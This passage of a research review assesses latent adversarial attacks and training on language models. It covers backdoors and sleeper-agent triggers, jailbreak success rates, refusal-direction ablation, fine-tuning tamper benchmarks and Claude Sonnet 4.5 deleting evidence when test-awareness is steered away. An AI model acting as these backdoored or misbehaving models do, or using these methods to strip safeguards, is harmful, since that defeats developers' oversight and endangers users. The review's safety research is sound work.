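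Steering against suspicion has an advantage over most latent attacks because the state it aims for probably resembles one that real inputs produce. Using a tool that translates latent states into text, Anthropic found suspicion, spoken or unspoken, in 7.6 percent of Mythos Preview's turns in audits but in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work at the company. A state without suspicion is therefore normal in use. But steering may also change other things, and Anthropic cautions that the model might be more suspicious in real situations with higher stakes.

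### What the prompts missed

Claude Sonnet 4.5's misconduct in the 100 scenarios is the clearest example of a failure that latent edits produced and the tested prompts did not. Schwinn and colleagues' recovery of unlearned facts is also good evidence that the facts were still hidden in the model, although prompts might have recovered them too. Che and colleagues found the largest failures that the prompts missed mainly by changing the weights.

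In all these cases, the prompts that missed the failure were a small sample. A hundred clean results don't rule out a failure rate of 3 percent, because a model with that rate would still pass all 100 about 5 percent of the time. That calculation applies only to scenarios like the ones tested, and scenarios that look less like tests might produce more failures.

Che and colleagues' prompt attacks also had to use the same text for every question, a restriction that real users do not face. PAIR normally writes a new prompt for each request, but here it had to produce a single ending for all of them. The handwritten attack was a short introduction that presented the questions as part of an answer key checked by experts. A user looking for particular information could rephrase the question, ask about one step at a time and adapt to each reply.

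Stronger prompts narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning did worse than the best of the five original input attacks on one of the 65 models, but worse than the UK institute's attack on five models. On the refusal-trained models, the researchers also tried Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. Single-turn tampering attacks generally did no better than Cascade, even though they could change the model itself, and they tended to succeed on the same models. If the researchers had stopped at their five single-turn input attacks, they would have credited tampering with finding failures that a longer conversation could also produce.

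Showing that no prompt can trigger a failure would require an argument about every possible input, and none of these experiments provides one. Anthropic responded to its steering results by calling for more realistic tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and recommended investigating the model's awareness of tests more deeply. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most useful next step would be to rewrite the scenarios until the unedited model no longer treats them as tests. If the unedited model then deleted the evidence, the latent edit would have predicted a failure that an ordinary input can cause.

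## Does training against latent attacks remove failures that inputs trigger?

Researchers can test whether latent attacks and inputs exploit the same faults without searching for a matching prompt. They plant a trojan in a model, then train the model to behave well under latent attacks without showing it the trigger. If the attacks activate the same circuitry as the trigger, this training should weaken the trojan. But almost any further training can make a model forget things, so training against latent attacks has to weaken the trojan more than other training on the same data does.

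### Training without a target

Casper and colleagues ran this test on an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model. They planted eight trojans in each model, then trained it further on clean data in three ways: under latent attacks, under attacks on the input or embeddings, and under random latent changes of the same size as the latent attacks. They varied the size limit and saved each model at several points during training. On a plot of ordinary accuracy against robustness, the models that no other model beats on both measures form a trade-off curve, and a larger area under it means better trade-offs.

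In the image classifier, ResNet-50, a small patch pasted onto the picture triggered four of the trojans, and a natural feature already present in some photographs triggered the other four. The researchers also tested 18 kinds of image attack that they had not used in training. Latent training increased the area under the curve 68 percent more than input training did for both the 18 attacks and the patch trojans, but only 1.5 percent more for the natural-feature trojans. Latent training therefore had almost no advantage on the natural-feature trojans, which are the closer parallel to an accidental failure. Input training was also a weak baseline for the 18 attacks, because it left most of the saved models more vulnerable to them than before.

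The text classifier, DeBERTa, detects whether a passage describes someone being injured. Each trojan was a mislabelled sentence repeated 250 times in the training data. Latent training did better by 1.1 percent on attacks written by people and by 1.0 percent on the trojans. For both language models, the competing method perturbed embeddings, so these experiments compare two depths of latent attack, not latent attacks with a search over text.

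In two experiments, the researchers planted the same trojans in Llama-2-7B-chat, which made it answer certain keywords with nonsense sentences. The experiments used different collections of good and bad replies. Latent training removed the trojans better with one collection, and embedding training did better with the other.

In some runs, training on clean data entrenched a trojan, making the model more likely to produce the nonsense sentence after its keyword. This happened under latent attacks, embedding attacks and random changes, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. Casper and colleagues could see this because they knew the triggers, but a developer who did not know them would have no warning.

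The researchers also chose layers that gave good accuracy and robustness. The best layer was near the end of ResNet-50 but near the start of the transformers. They found latent training less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training. A developer worried about an unforeseen failure has no test for that failure to guide the choice of layer or size limit, so the published results may overstate what the method would achieve in practice.

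The weak results on language models are unsurprising because the attacks were untargeted. An attacker can spoil an ordinary reply in many ways, and few of them involve producing a trojan's output, such as the sentence about pineapples and laundry. If the attack never activates the trojan's circuitry, there is no particular reason to expect training against the attack to change that circuitry.

### Training against a chosen behaviour

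Sheshadri and colleagues aimed their latent attacks at the behaviour they wanted to remove. For jailbreaks, each training example consisted of a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal. While the attack pushed the model towards the harmful reply, training adjusted the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. They also mixed in ordinary conversations, or used them to penalise changes in the model's usual answers, which helped keep the model useful.

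This method used no jailbreak prompts in training, so any resistance to them had to carry over from other examples. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, success rate | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of a harmful reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
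| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU score) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement on four of the five attacks. Adding embedding and latent attacks to the training reduced success rates further on all five, but also lowered general-knowledge scores by about 2.5 points. The table doesn't show how much of this effect came from embedding attacks and how much from deeper ones. The researchers also tried embedding attacks without the deeper ones in Llama-2-7B. No jailbreak then succeeded more than 4.3 percent of the time, which left little room for the deeper attacks to help.

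The method's clearest advantage is that it needs far less compute than R2D2, an earlier defence that trains a model against prompts found by GCG. Compared with plain refusal training, R2D2 needs 6,558 times as many passes through the network, while the latent method needs nine times as many. On Llama-2-7B, the latent method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

The automatic grader may have overcounted the remaining failures, since the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the replies it marked as harmful were harmless. But they also found a simple jailbreak by hand, which was to ask about the history of Molotov cocktails and then ask how someone makes one.

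For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used five models in which Rando and colleagues had planted a keyword that makes the model comply with harmful requests. They trained each model to prefer harmless replies, with and without latent attacks that pushed it towards harmful ones, and did not use the keyword. A separate model then scored the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the scores for four of the keywords:

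| Keyword | Before training | Ordinary training | With latent attacks | With latent attacks, keyword absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Ordinary training entrenched the backdoor behind the fifth keyword, CalatheaOrnata, whereas training with latent attacks greatly weakened it.

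These results are the best evidence that latent attacks can reach circuitry that an unknown trigger activates. They don't show that latent training removes backdoors completely, because the keywords still lowered the scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points afterwards. The researchers also knew roughly what the backdoors did and aimed the attacks at that behaviour. The experiment therefore tested an unknown trigger for a known failure, which is an easier problem than removing a failure nobody has imagined.

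Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the "sleeper agent" problem, but they tested it on Rando and colleagues' models, not on the original sleeper agents. Hubinger and colleagues trained those agents to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and adversarial training sometimes strengthened that behaviour.

Their unlearning results suggest that training against latent attacks suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. The training made it harder to prompt a model for knowledge of the Harry Potter books that it had unlearned. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.116 to 0.039 with the training, while its general knowledge score fell from 0.456 to 0.439. But dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge was easy to restore. Fine-tuning on the same two texts up to 20 times restored 75 percent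 of the lost performance in models that used other unlearning methods and 60 percent in those trained against latent attacks. In later tests by Che and colleagues, adding latent training to the unlearning method RMU did not make models more resistant to prompts.

The researchers hypothesised that latent training removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour, and they say their results "support but do not yet confirm" this. The quick relearning is evidence against the hypothesis, at least for knowledge.

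### How latent training changes refusal

If latent training made refusal less dependent on a single direction, removing that direction should weaken refusal less. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, using three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained against embedding attacks, and one trained with Casper and colleagues' code against untargeted attacks at layer 4. They computed each version's refusal direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, removed it at every layer, and sent the model 520 harmful requests.

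With each model's own refusal direction removed, the original model refused 20.4 percent of the requests, the embedding-trained model 38.1 percent, and the latent-trained model 16.9 percent. The embedding-trained model was clearly the most resistant, and there is no sign that latent training protected the model against this attack. Abbas and colleagues describe the latent-trained model as notably worse than the original, but the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (13.7 to 20.1 percent for the latent-trained model and 16.9 to 23.9 percent for the original).

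The researchers also examined how the latent states for harmful and harmless instructions differed. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The two leading directions accounted for 49 and 5 percent of the variation in the original model, and 54 and 20 percent in the latent-trained model.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training concentrates refusal so that a single vector captures it better. In their tests, the latent-trained model's refusal direction was also the most effective for attacking all three versions of the model. But the first direction's share rose by only five points, while the second's quadrupled. That looks more like refusal spread over two directions, and removing one vector can't eliminate both. The experiment covers one model and one way of attacking refusal,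 so it doesn't establish which description is right.

Mishra and colleagues found that steering still worked on a Llama-3-8B model trained against latent attacks, while their text attack did not. This fits the view that such training suppresses harmful behaviour without removing it.

### Later tests on jailbreaks

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) later tested latent-trained models against a wider range of prompts in *MixAT*. They sent 40 harmful requests to each model using seven methods: asking directly, GCG, and five kinds of jailbreak that use rewritten or handmade prompts. They counted a request as a failure if at least one method obtained a harmful reply. They also measured how many harmless but harmful-sounding requests each model answered.

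| Version of Llama-3-8B | Harmful requests that succeeded at least once | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Embedding attacks | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Latent attacks, Sheshadri and colleagues' released model | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Latent attacks, retrained from the public code | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 15.0% | 47.6% |

The released model resisted attacks fairly well, but Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce its robustness with the published code. PAIR succeeded on 20 percent of requests to the released model, compared with 3.3 percent in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests, though the requests and grading differed. On another model, Zephyr-7B, latent training was hard to tune because robustness came with sharp losses in usefulness.

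The table also suggests that part of the robustness comes from general caution. The released model resisted more attacks than the retrained one, but it also refused more harmless requests. But caution can't explain all of the robustness, because the model trained on embedding attacks refused more than half of the harmless requests and still failed on 82.5 percent of the harmful ones.

MixAT is designed to cover more of the prompts that attackers use. It rewrites a harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, then adds an adversarial perturbation to the embeddings of the rewritten text. Training therefore starts from states that real prompts produce and explores nearby ones. Combining rewritten prompts and perturbations in training gave a failure rate of 25 percent, compared with 37.5 percent when they were used separately. However, MixAT's lead over the released latent-trained model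 was only six requests out of 40, which could be chance.

In October 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, which reran targeted latent training on three models and scored replies from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. On Llama-3-8B, targeted training lowered the average score under GCG from 29.8 to 4.5 and under prompts in other languages from 10.0 to 4.2. Under CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks, the score fell only from 22.3 to 19.2. The model's refusal rate on harmless requests near the safety boundary rose from 10 to 38 percent.

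Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness against code to narrow training. A targeted attacker always pushes the model towards the same kind of reply, usually direct compliance, so the model is never trained to resist anything else. Their alternative adds 64 vectors at layer 10 and adjusts them, without specifying a bad reply, to produce changes at layer 20 that are large, consistent across harmful requests, and different from one another.

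They do this by maximising the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. If 64 changes of length 1 all point the same way, their nuclear norm is √64 = 8, but if they are all perpendicular, it is 64. The attacker therefore scores higher by finding different effects than by repeating one. The trainer then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all 64 vectors.

This lowered the CodeChameleon score on Llama-3-8B to 8.3, and the rate of unnecessary refusals was 20 percent, about half that of targeted training. The method also outperformed targeted training against nearly every attack on all three models. It still requires harmful requests to train on, so it covers more of the ways a model can fail on a known kind of request but doesn't cover unknown kinds of harm.

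He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tried to reduce the computation that latent training needs. Their method leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction to the latent states. It computes each attack on a pruned copy of the model, which keeps the neurons that seem to matter most based on their activations and gradients. This reduced computation per training step by 30 percent on average, but left the model less robust than full latent training did. On Llama-3.1-8B, trained to classify film reviews, GCG attacks succeeded 97 percent of the time with no defence, 2 percent with full latent training, and 15 percent with the new method. Corrections worked much better in early or middle layers than in late ones, which agrees with Casper and colleagues' choice of early layers in transformers.

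The main jailbreak result has therefore held up: latent training can make a model more resistant to prompts it never saw in training, and it takes little compute. But later tests contradict the claim that the model loses little usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8 percent of benign requests, while later tests with harder examples produced far more unnecessary refusals. How much the training improves resistance also varies with the code, the model and the type of jailbreak.

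### Shared circuitry behind backdoors

None of these later papers repeats the trojan experiments, but other work has tested the underlying idea that different triggers use the same circuitry. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted pairs of backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. The triggers were odd words, imitations of Shakespeare or the Bible, and particular sentence structures. For each trigger, the researchers averaged the change it made to the latent state.

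From the middle layers onward, changes from triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Even the changes from an odd word and a literary style had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. The changes may be similar partly because the triggers produce similar replies, so the researchers also tested whether removing one backdoor affected another. They planted a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing that trigger.

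In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the dummy cut the success rate of an unknown word trigger from 84 to 1 percent and that of a Shakespearean style from 93 to 7 percent. Ordinary refusal training left these rates at 58 and 88 percent, so more refusal training alone does not explain the improvement. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that training a model to ignore one trigger can suppress others, in three model families.

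This supports the premise behind latent training, but an existing latent method did worse in the same tests. BEEAR, which removes backdoors by training against perturbations of internal states, reduced the word trigger's success rate to 8 percent but also cut the model's usefulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The Shakespearean style still succeeded 59 percent of the time after BEEAR training. A latent attack may fail to isolate shared circuitry even if it exists.

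### Is latent training only a form of regularisation?

A simpler explanation for the successes is that latent perturbations might act as regularisation, which is any constraint or disturbance in training that stops a model from relying on fragile details of its data. Adding noise is a common form of regularisation, and latent perturbations might similarly weaken trojans and jailbreaks without activating the circuitry behind them.

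Casper and colleagues also trained with random latent changes to test whether noise of a given size could explain the results. Latent attacks usually gave better trade-offs between accuracy and robustness than random changes did, so noise alone is not enough. The advantage was clearest in the image classifier. In the text classifier, it appeared mainly where accuracy and robustness were in balance.

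But random changes of equal size are a weak control. In a latent state of 4,096 numbers, a small gradient attack typically changes the loss about 64 times as much as a random change does, so it could work better because it disturbs the model more, not because it activates the right circuitry. For example, when Chen and colleagues optimised their 64 vectors without changing their length, the share of harmful replies rose from 17 percent to roughly two thirds.

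An experiment by He and colleagues has the same limitation. They trained a small model, Pythia-1.4B, against attacks computed on pruned copies of it. GCG's success rate fell from 97 to 33 percent when they chose the pruned neurons carefully, but only to 95 percent when they pruned the same number at random. This shows that not every perturbation works, but the attacks from the randomly pruned copy probably disturbed the full model less.

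A better control would use latent attacks that disturb the model just as much but push it towards an unrelated behaviour. The nearest existing comparison is between targeted and untargeted attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training against untargeted attacks worked about as well as training against targeted ones for some jailbreaks and much worse for others, which suggests that part of the benefit is general and part depends on the target.

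The effect of a dummy backdoor also depends somewhat on the behaviour it triggers. When Iwahana and colleagues planted and removed a dummy that made the model insult the user, a backdoor for harmful requests did not reliably disappear. If planting and removing any backdoor acted as general regularisation, the dummy's behaviour should have mattered much less.

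## How general the weakness is across models

Most experiments on latent training used Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To test whether the weakness is general, researchers would need to attack models with other sizes, architectures and training methods, and perhaps attack every layer of a network too. But testing more models cannot establish that every deep network must be weak in this way.

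Model size is the best-tested of these factors. Together, Fort and Arditi et al. attacked language models with 33 million to 72 billion parameters, but nearly all were ordinary transformers with no special training against latent attacks. The evidence on layers and robust training begins with image classifiers.

### Inner layers of robust image classifiers

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) attacked the inner layers of classifiers that had learned to resist image attacks through Mądry and colleagues' method. They used five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

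For each layer, they measured the largest change that the image attack caused in any single neuron on each test image, then averaged this over all the images. They set the layer's size limit, ε, in proportion to that average.

On every dataset, the classifiers were less accurate under latent attacks than under image attacks. Accuracy generally fell as the attack moved to deeper layers, then rose again in the last few.

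The limit is looser than it looks, because it lets every neuron change as much as the one an image attack changes most. Suppose an image attack moves one neuron out of 1,000 by 0.5 and the rest by 0.01. The latent state moves a straight-line distance of 0.59. A latent attacker who may change every neuron by 0.5 can move it by 15.8, about 27 times as far. Some of the extra weakness at inner layers may come from the larger changes the latent attacker is allowed to make.

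Kumari and colleagues also measured Lipschitz constants. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it, so a low constant means that small changes have small effects. When a network consists of a first part f and a second part g,

constant of the whole network ≤ constant of f × constant of g

The researchers estimated these constants by adding noise near test examples. Adversarial training lowered the whole network's constant but had no consistent effect on those of the later parts alone. The inequality shows how this can happen. If f shrinks every change to a tenth of its size and g enlarges it fivefold, the whole network halves the change. Training on attacked images rewards only the combined effect, so g can remain very sensitive even without superposition.

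The inner weakness also had some connection with images. Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers for a few more passes through the data, using either ordinary adversarial training, random noise at an inner layer, or latent attacks at that layer. Accuracy under image attacks was then:

| Dataset | More adversarial training | With latent noise | With latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.1% | 47.0% | 53.8% |
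| CIFAR-100 | 22.7% | 22.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 54.6% | 54.7% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet, nine classes | 17.5% | 18.8% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 93.8% | 93.6% | 94.2% |

These figures come from the best layer for each dataset, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. Still, training against latent attacks made four of the five classifiers clearly harder to attack through images, while adding noise instead did not.

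In another experiment, the researchers turned latent attacks back into images. They found a damaging latent change, adjusted the pixels to reproduce it as closely as possible, then repeated both steps. This worked about as well as attacking the image directly. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy was 47.5 percent under this attack and 47.4 percent under ordinary projected gradient descent. The best results came from layers near the input, so they don't show that images can exploit weaknesses deeper in the network.

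Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, later concluded that the weakness lies instead in the early layers, which extract simple features such as edges. They retrained different portions of two common kinds of classifier, VGG and ResNet, on ordinary and attacked images, and found that retraining only the later layers did not make the classifiers robust.

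This result seems to conflict with that of Kumari and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Robust early layers can protect a fragile later part of the model from an image attack, which has to pass through them, but not from a latent attack, which skips them.

Layers within one network also differ in which attacks fool them. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) used simple classifiers to read a prediction from each inner layer of ResNet152, a large image classifier. When an image fooled the final layer, the classifiers on the inner layers still assigned it to its original class. The layers fell into three rough groups (early, middle and late), and the attacks that fooled each group only partly overlapped. Combining the layers' predictions gave the network some resistance to attack.

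Classifiers have also become more robust since 2019. The best of the 18 classifiers that Salvatore and colleagues compared was 71 percent accurate under image attacks of the size Kumari and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. But Salvatore and colleagues attacked only images, so their results do not show whether the inner layers also became more robust.

### Twenty-one language models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison of language models in *TAMPERBENCH*, testing 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters: eight from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, six from Llama 3, two from Mistral, and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

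Eight of the nine attacks fine-tuned the weights, and the ninth optimised embeddings. Two of the fine-tuning attacks used harmful examples, two used harmless text, one used harmful examples in French, and three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak phrase to the harmful examples.

For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how compliant, specific and convincing a harmful reply is. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10 percent. Without this cap, an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be of much use. Harmful fine-tuning without the cap reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score by about 41 percentage points.

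Every model scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack against it, which was usually jailbreak-tuning. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which used fewer harmful examples, the lowest such score was 0.68.

A model can score high without an attack having removed a safeguard. Eight of the 21 models are base models, which have not had the later training that produces a chat assistant. In a small manual check, the Llama base models mostly continued a harmful prompt instead of answering it, so fine-tuning partly taught them to answer. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.65 before any attack.

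The result also provides little evidence about latent-space attacks. The embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a group that includes all five defended models, but it was at a disadvantage. Each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so Hossain and colleagues used a single setting instead of searching for the best of 40. The attack adjusted 20 vectors in 100 signed steps of 0.001, so no number in them could change by more than 0.1. The researchers used only fine-tuning attacks when they extended the benchmark to models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

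The five defences were latent adversarial training, circuit breakers (also called representation rerouting), TAR, ReFAT and a contrastive method. ReFAT trains a model to refuse while an attack removes its refusal direction. Each of the five models still exceeded 0.74 under its worst attack.

TAR lowered the average score across malicious attacks the most, from 0.76 to 0.41 as measured by a second StrongREJECT grader. But the TAR model scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the other four models scored at least 40 percent.

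### Embedding attacks on defended models

The contrastive method comes from Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, who tested embedding attacks more thoroughly. Their training moves the latent states of harmful replies away from where they were in the original model and gathers them together. If h is the old state of a harmful reply, h′ its new state and c the average of the new harmful states, part of the penalty is

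max(0, distance(h′, c) − distance(h′, h) + m)

This term falls to zero once h′ is closer to c than to h by at least the margin m. A similar term keeps harmless states near their old positions and away from c. The loss is called a triplet loss because it compares three points. One version of the method also inserts a small attack network at a random layer during training, which makes it a form of latent adversarial training.

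The researchers attacked each model with 41 harmful requests at six settings and kept the most harmful reply to each request. Two automatic judges graded the replies. The last column gives results for GCG, the search over prompts, on 80 requests.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT judge | GCG, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 90% | 19% |
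| Circuit breakers | 90% | 29% | 1% |
| RepBend, a related defence | 73% | 39% | 0% |
| Triplet | 66% | 12% | 0% |
| Triplet with latent attacks in training | 76% | 5% | 0% |

Attacks on the last model succeeded for only two of the 41 requests according to the StrongREJECT judge, but for 31 according to the HarmBench judge. Simko and colleagues think that the HarmBench judge relies too much on how a reply begins, and some replies it marked as harmful were nonsense. Embedding attacks usually force an agreeable opening, so such a judge will tend to overstate their success.

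The attack's success also depended on its setting. With one setting, it succeeded on 20 percent of requests to the RepBend model and 2 percent to the circuit-breaker model. With another, it succeeded on 2 percent for RepBend and 12 percent for the circuit breaker. A tester who used only one setting could have ranked either defence first, which is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the mild embedding results in TamperBench.

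These models are the clearest evidence that the weakness is not uniform, but their resistance is narrow. Simko and colleagues warn that other attacks on latent states might succeed. The same defence protected Mistral 7B less well than Llama, and it did little to protect against changes to the weights. In the earlier version of TamperBench, the triplet model's worst-case score was within 0.01 of the undefended model's.

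### Newer models

Better safety training might have made newer models harder to attack. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove refusal, usually by deleting the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did. Young also tested Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), which adjusts weight matrices directly without looking for a direction.

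After each edit, Young counted how many of 972 harmful requests the model still refused. With methods that delete directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older model's to 37 points higher. With ARA, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only the OLMo pair's increase clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs, and only with methods that delete directions.

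The choice of requests could reverse the result. The newer Gemma model seemed more resistant on requests for malicious code but less resistant on public sets of harmful requests. After one edit, Gemma-4-31B refused more often than before.

A failed edit does not prove that a model's refusal is well protected. Young points out that some newer architectures normalise a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can restore part of a deleted direction. Each search also stopped after 100 trials, and an attacker with more time might have succeeded. Young cites an earlier study of 24 open models in which susceptibility depended more on safety training and architecture than on size.

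Defences against fine-tuning don't necessarily help against simpler edits. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose safety training began in pretraining, and a Llama model with a safeguard meant to make it break down under harmful fine-tuning. Removing refusal from the latent states or supplying malicious prompts substantially increased harmful replies. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) likewise found that abliteration worked on models with such defences. Including abliteration in safety training, as the paper proposes, reduced the success of both abliteration and fine-tuning.

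### Other architectures and closed models

Subtracting a refusal vector from the residual stream weakens refusal in mixture-of-experts models, a design that many large language models now use. Each layer of such a model has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested the subtraction on GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. It made the models answer 65 to 95 percent of harmful requests, depending on the model and its system prompt. A fixed edit might have been less reliable when different tokens go to different experts, but the experts all write to the same stream, so the edit works whichever ones the router picks.

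Vectors computed from a single expert had 78 percent of the full edit's effect on average when the researchers could choose the best layer and token position for them. At the layer and position that worked best for the full edit, they had only 54 percent. Marbut and colleagues also found that the experts the router chose more often for harmful requests were not reliably the best for steering. They conclude that refusal is spread unevenly across these models and that no single mechanism controls it.

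Reasoning models also seem to have this weakness. Removing the refusal direction worked on the four models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, and GPT-OSS 20B also reasons before it answers. The evidence is weaker for designs other than transformers, since Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produced only nonsense after the same edit.

Diffusion models, which refine a whole image or text over many steps, could be more or less vulnerable than other models. An attacker has many chances to intervene, but later steps might also repair an early change. TamperBench and the studies by Young and by Marbut and colleagues did not include any diffusion models.

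Outsiders cannot edit the latent states of closed frontier models, so evidence about these models depends on what their developers publish. Anthropic's steering tests on Claude did not search for the most damaging change to the latent states, so they don't show how these models would respond to a worst-case attack.

### Would a uniform weakness be surprising?

TamperBench's results support the claim that all 21 models it tested can be made harmful by some internal change, usually to the weights. They do not establish this for all deep models. Even if the 21 models were independent random choices, up to 13 percent of models could still be resistant, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. But the models come from only three families, and with three independent choices the figure would be 63 percent.

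Latent-space attacks have worked on most of the undefended language models researchers have tried, including sparse ones, but their success against defended models varies with the defence, the attack and the judge.

An attacker with unlimited control over latent states can make almost any language model fail. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final latent state with a vector for that token. If all these vectors have the same length, the attacker can give token t the highest score by setting the final state equal to t's vector, because that vector's dot product with itself is larger than with any other token's vector. Repeating this at every position produces any text the attacker chooses. Real token vectors differ somewhat in length, so a few tokens may be out of reach. The same attack would work on a model with random weights, so its success is not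 evidence about safety training or what the model knows.

Unlimited access to the weights is just as powerful, since an attacker could replace them all with those of a harmful model. So TamperBench is informative because of how little its attacks needed. The fine-tuning attacks used 1,350 examples and left at least 90 percent of each model's MMLU-Pro score intact.

Finding the same weakness across models would be more surprising if small latent changes, no larger than those real inputs cause, triggered it even in models trained to resist such changes. Kumari and colleagues came closest to testing this, but they studied only image classifiers, and their limits on latent changes may have allowed some that no image could produce.
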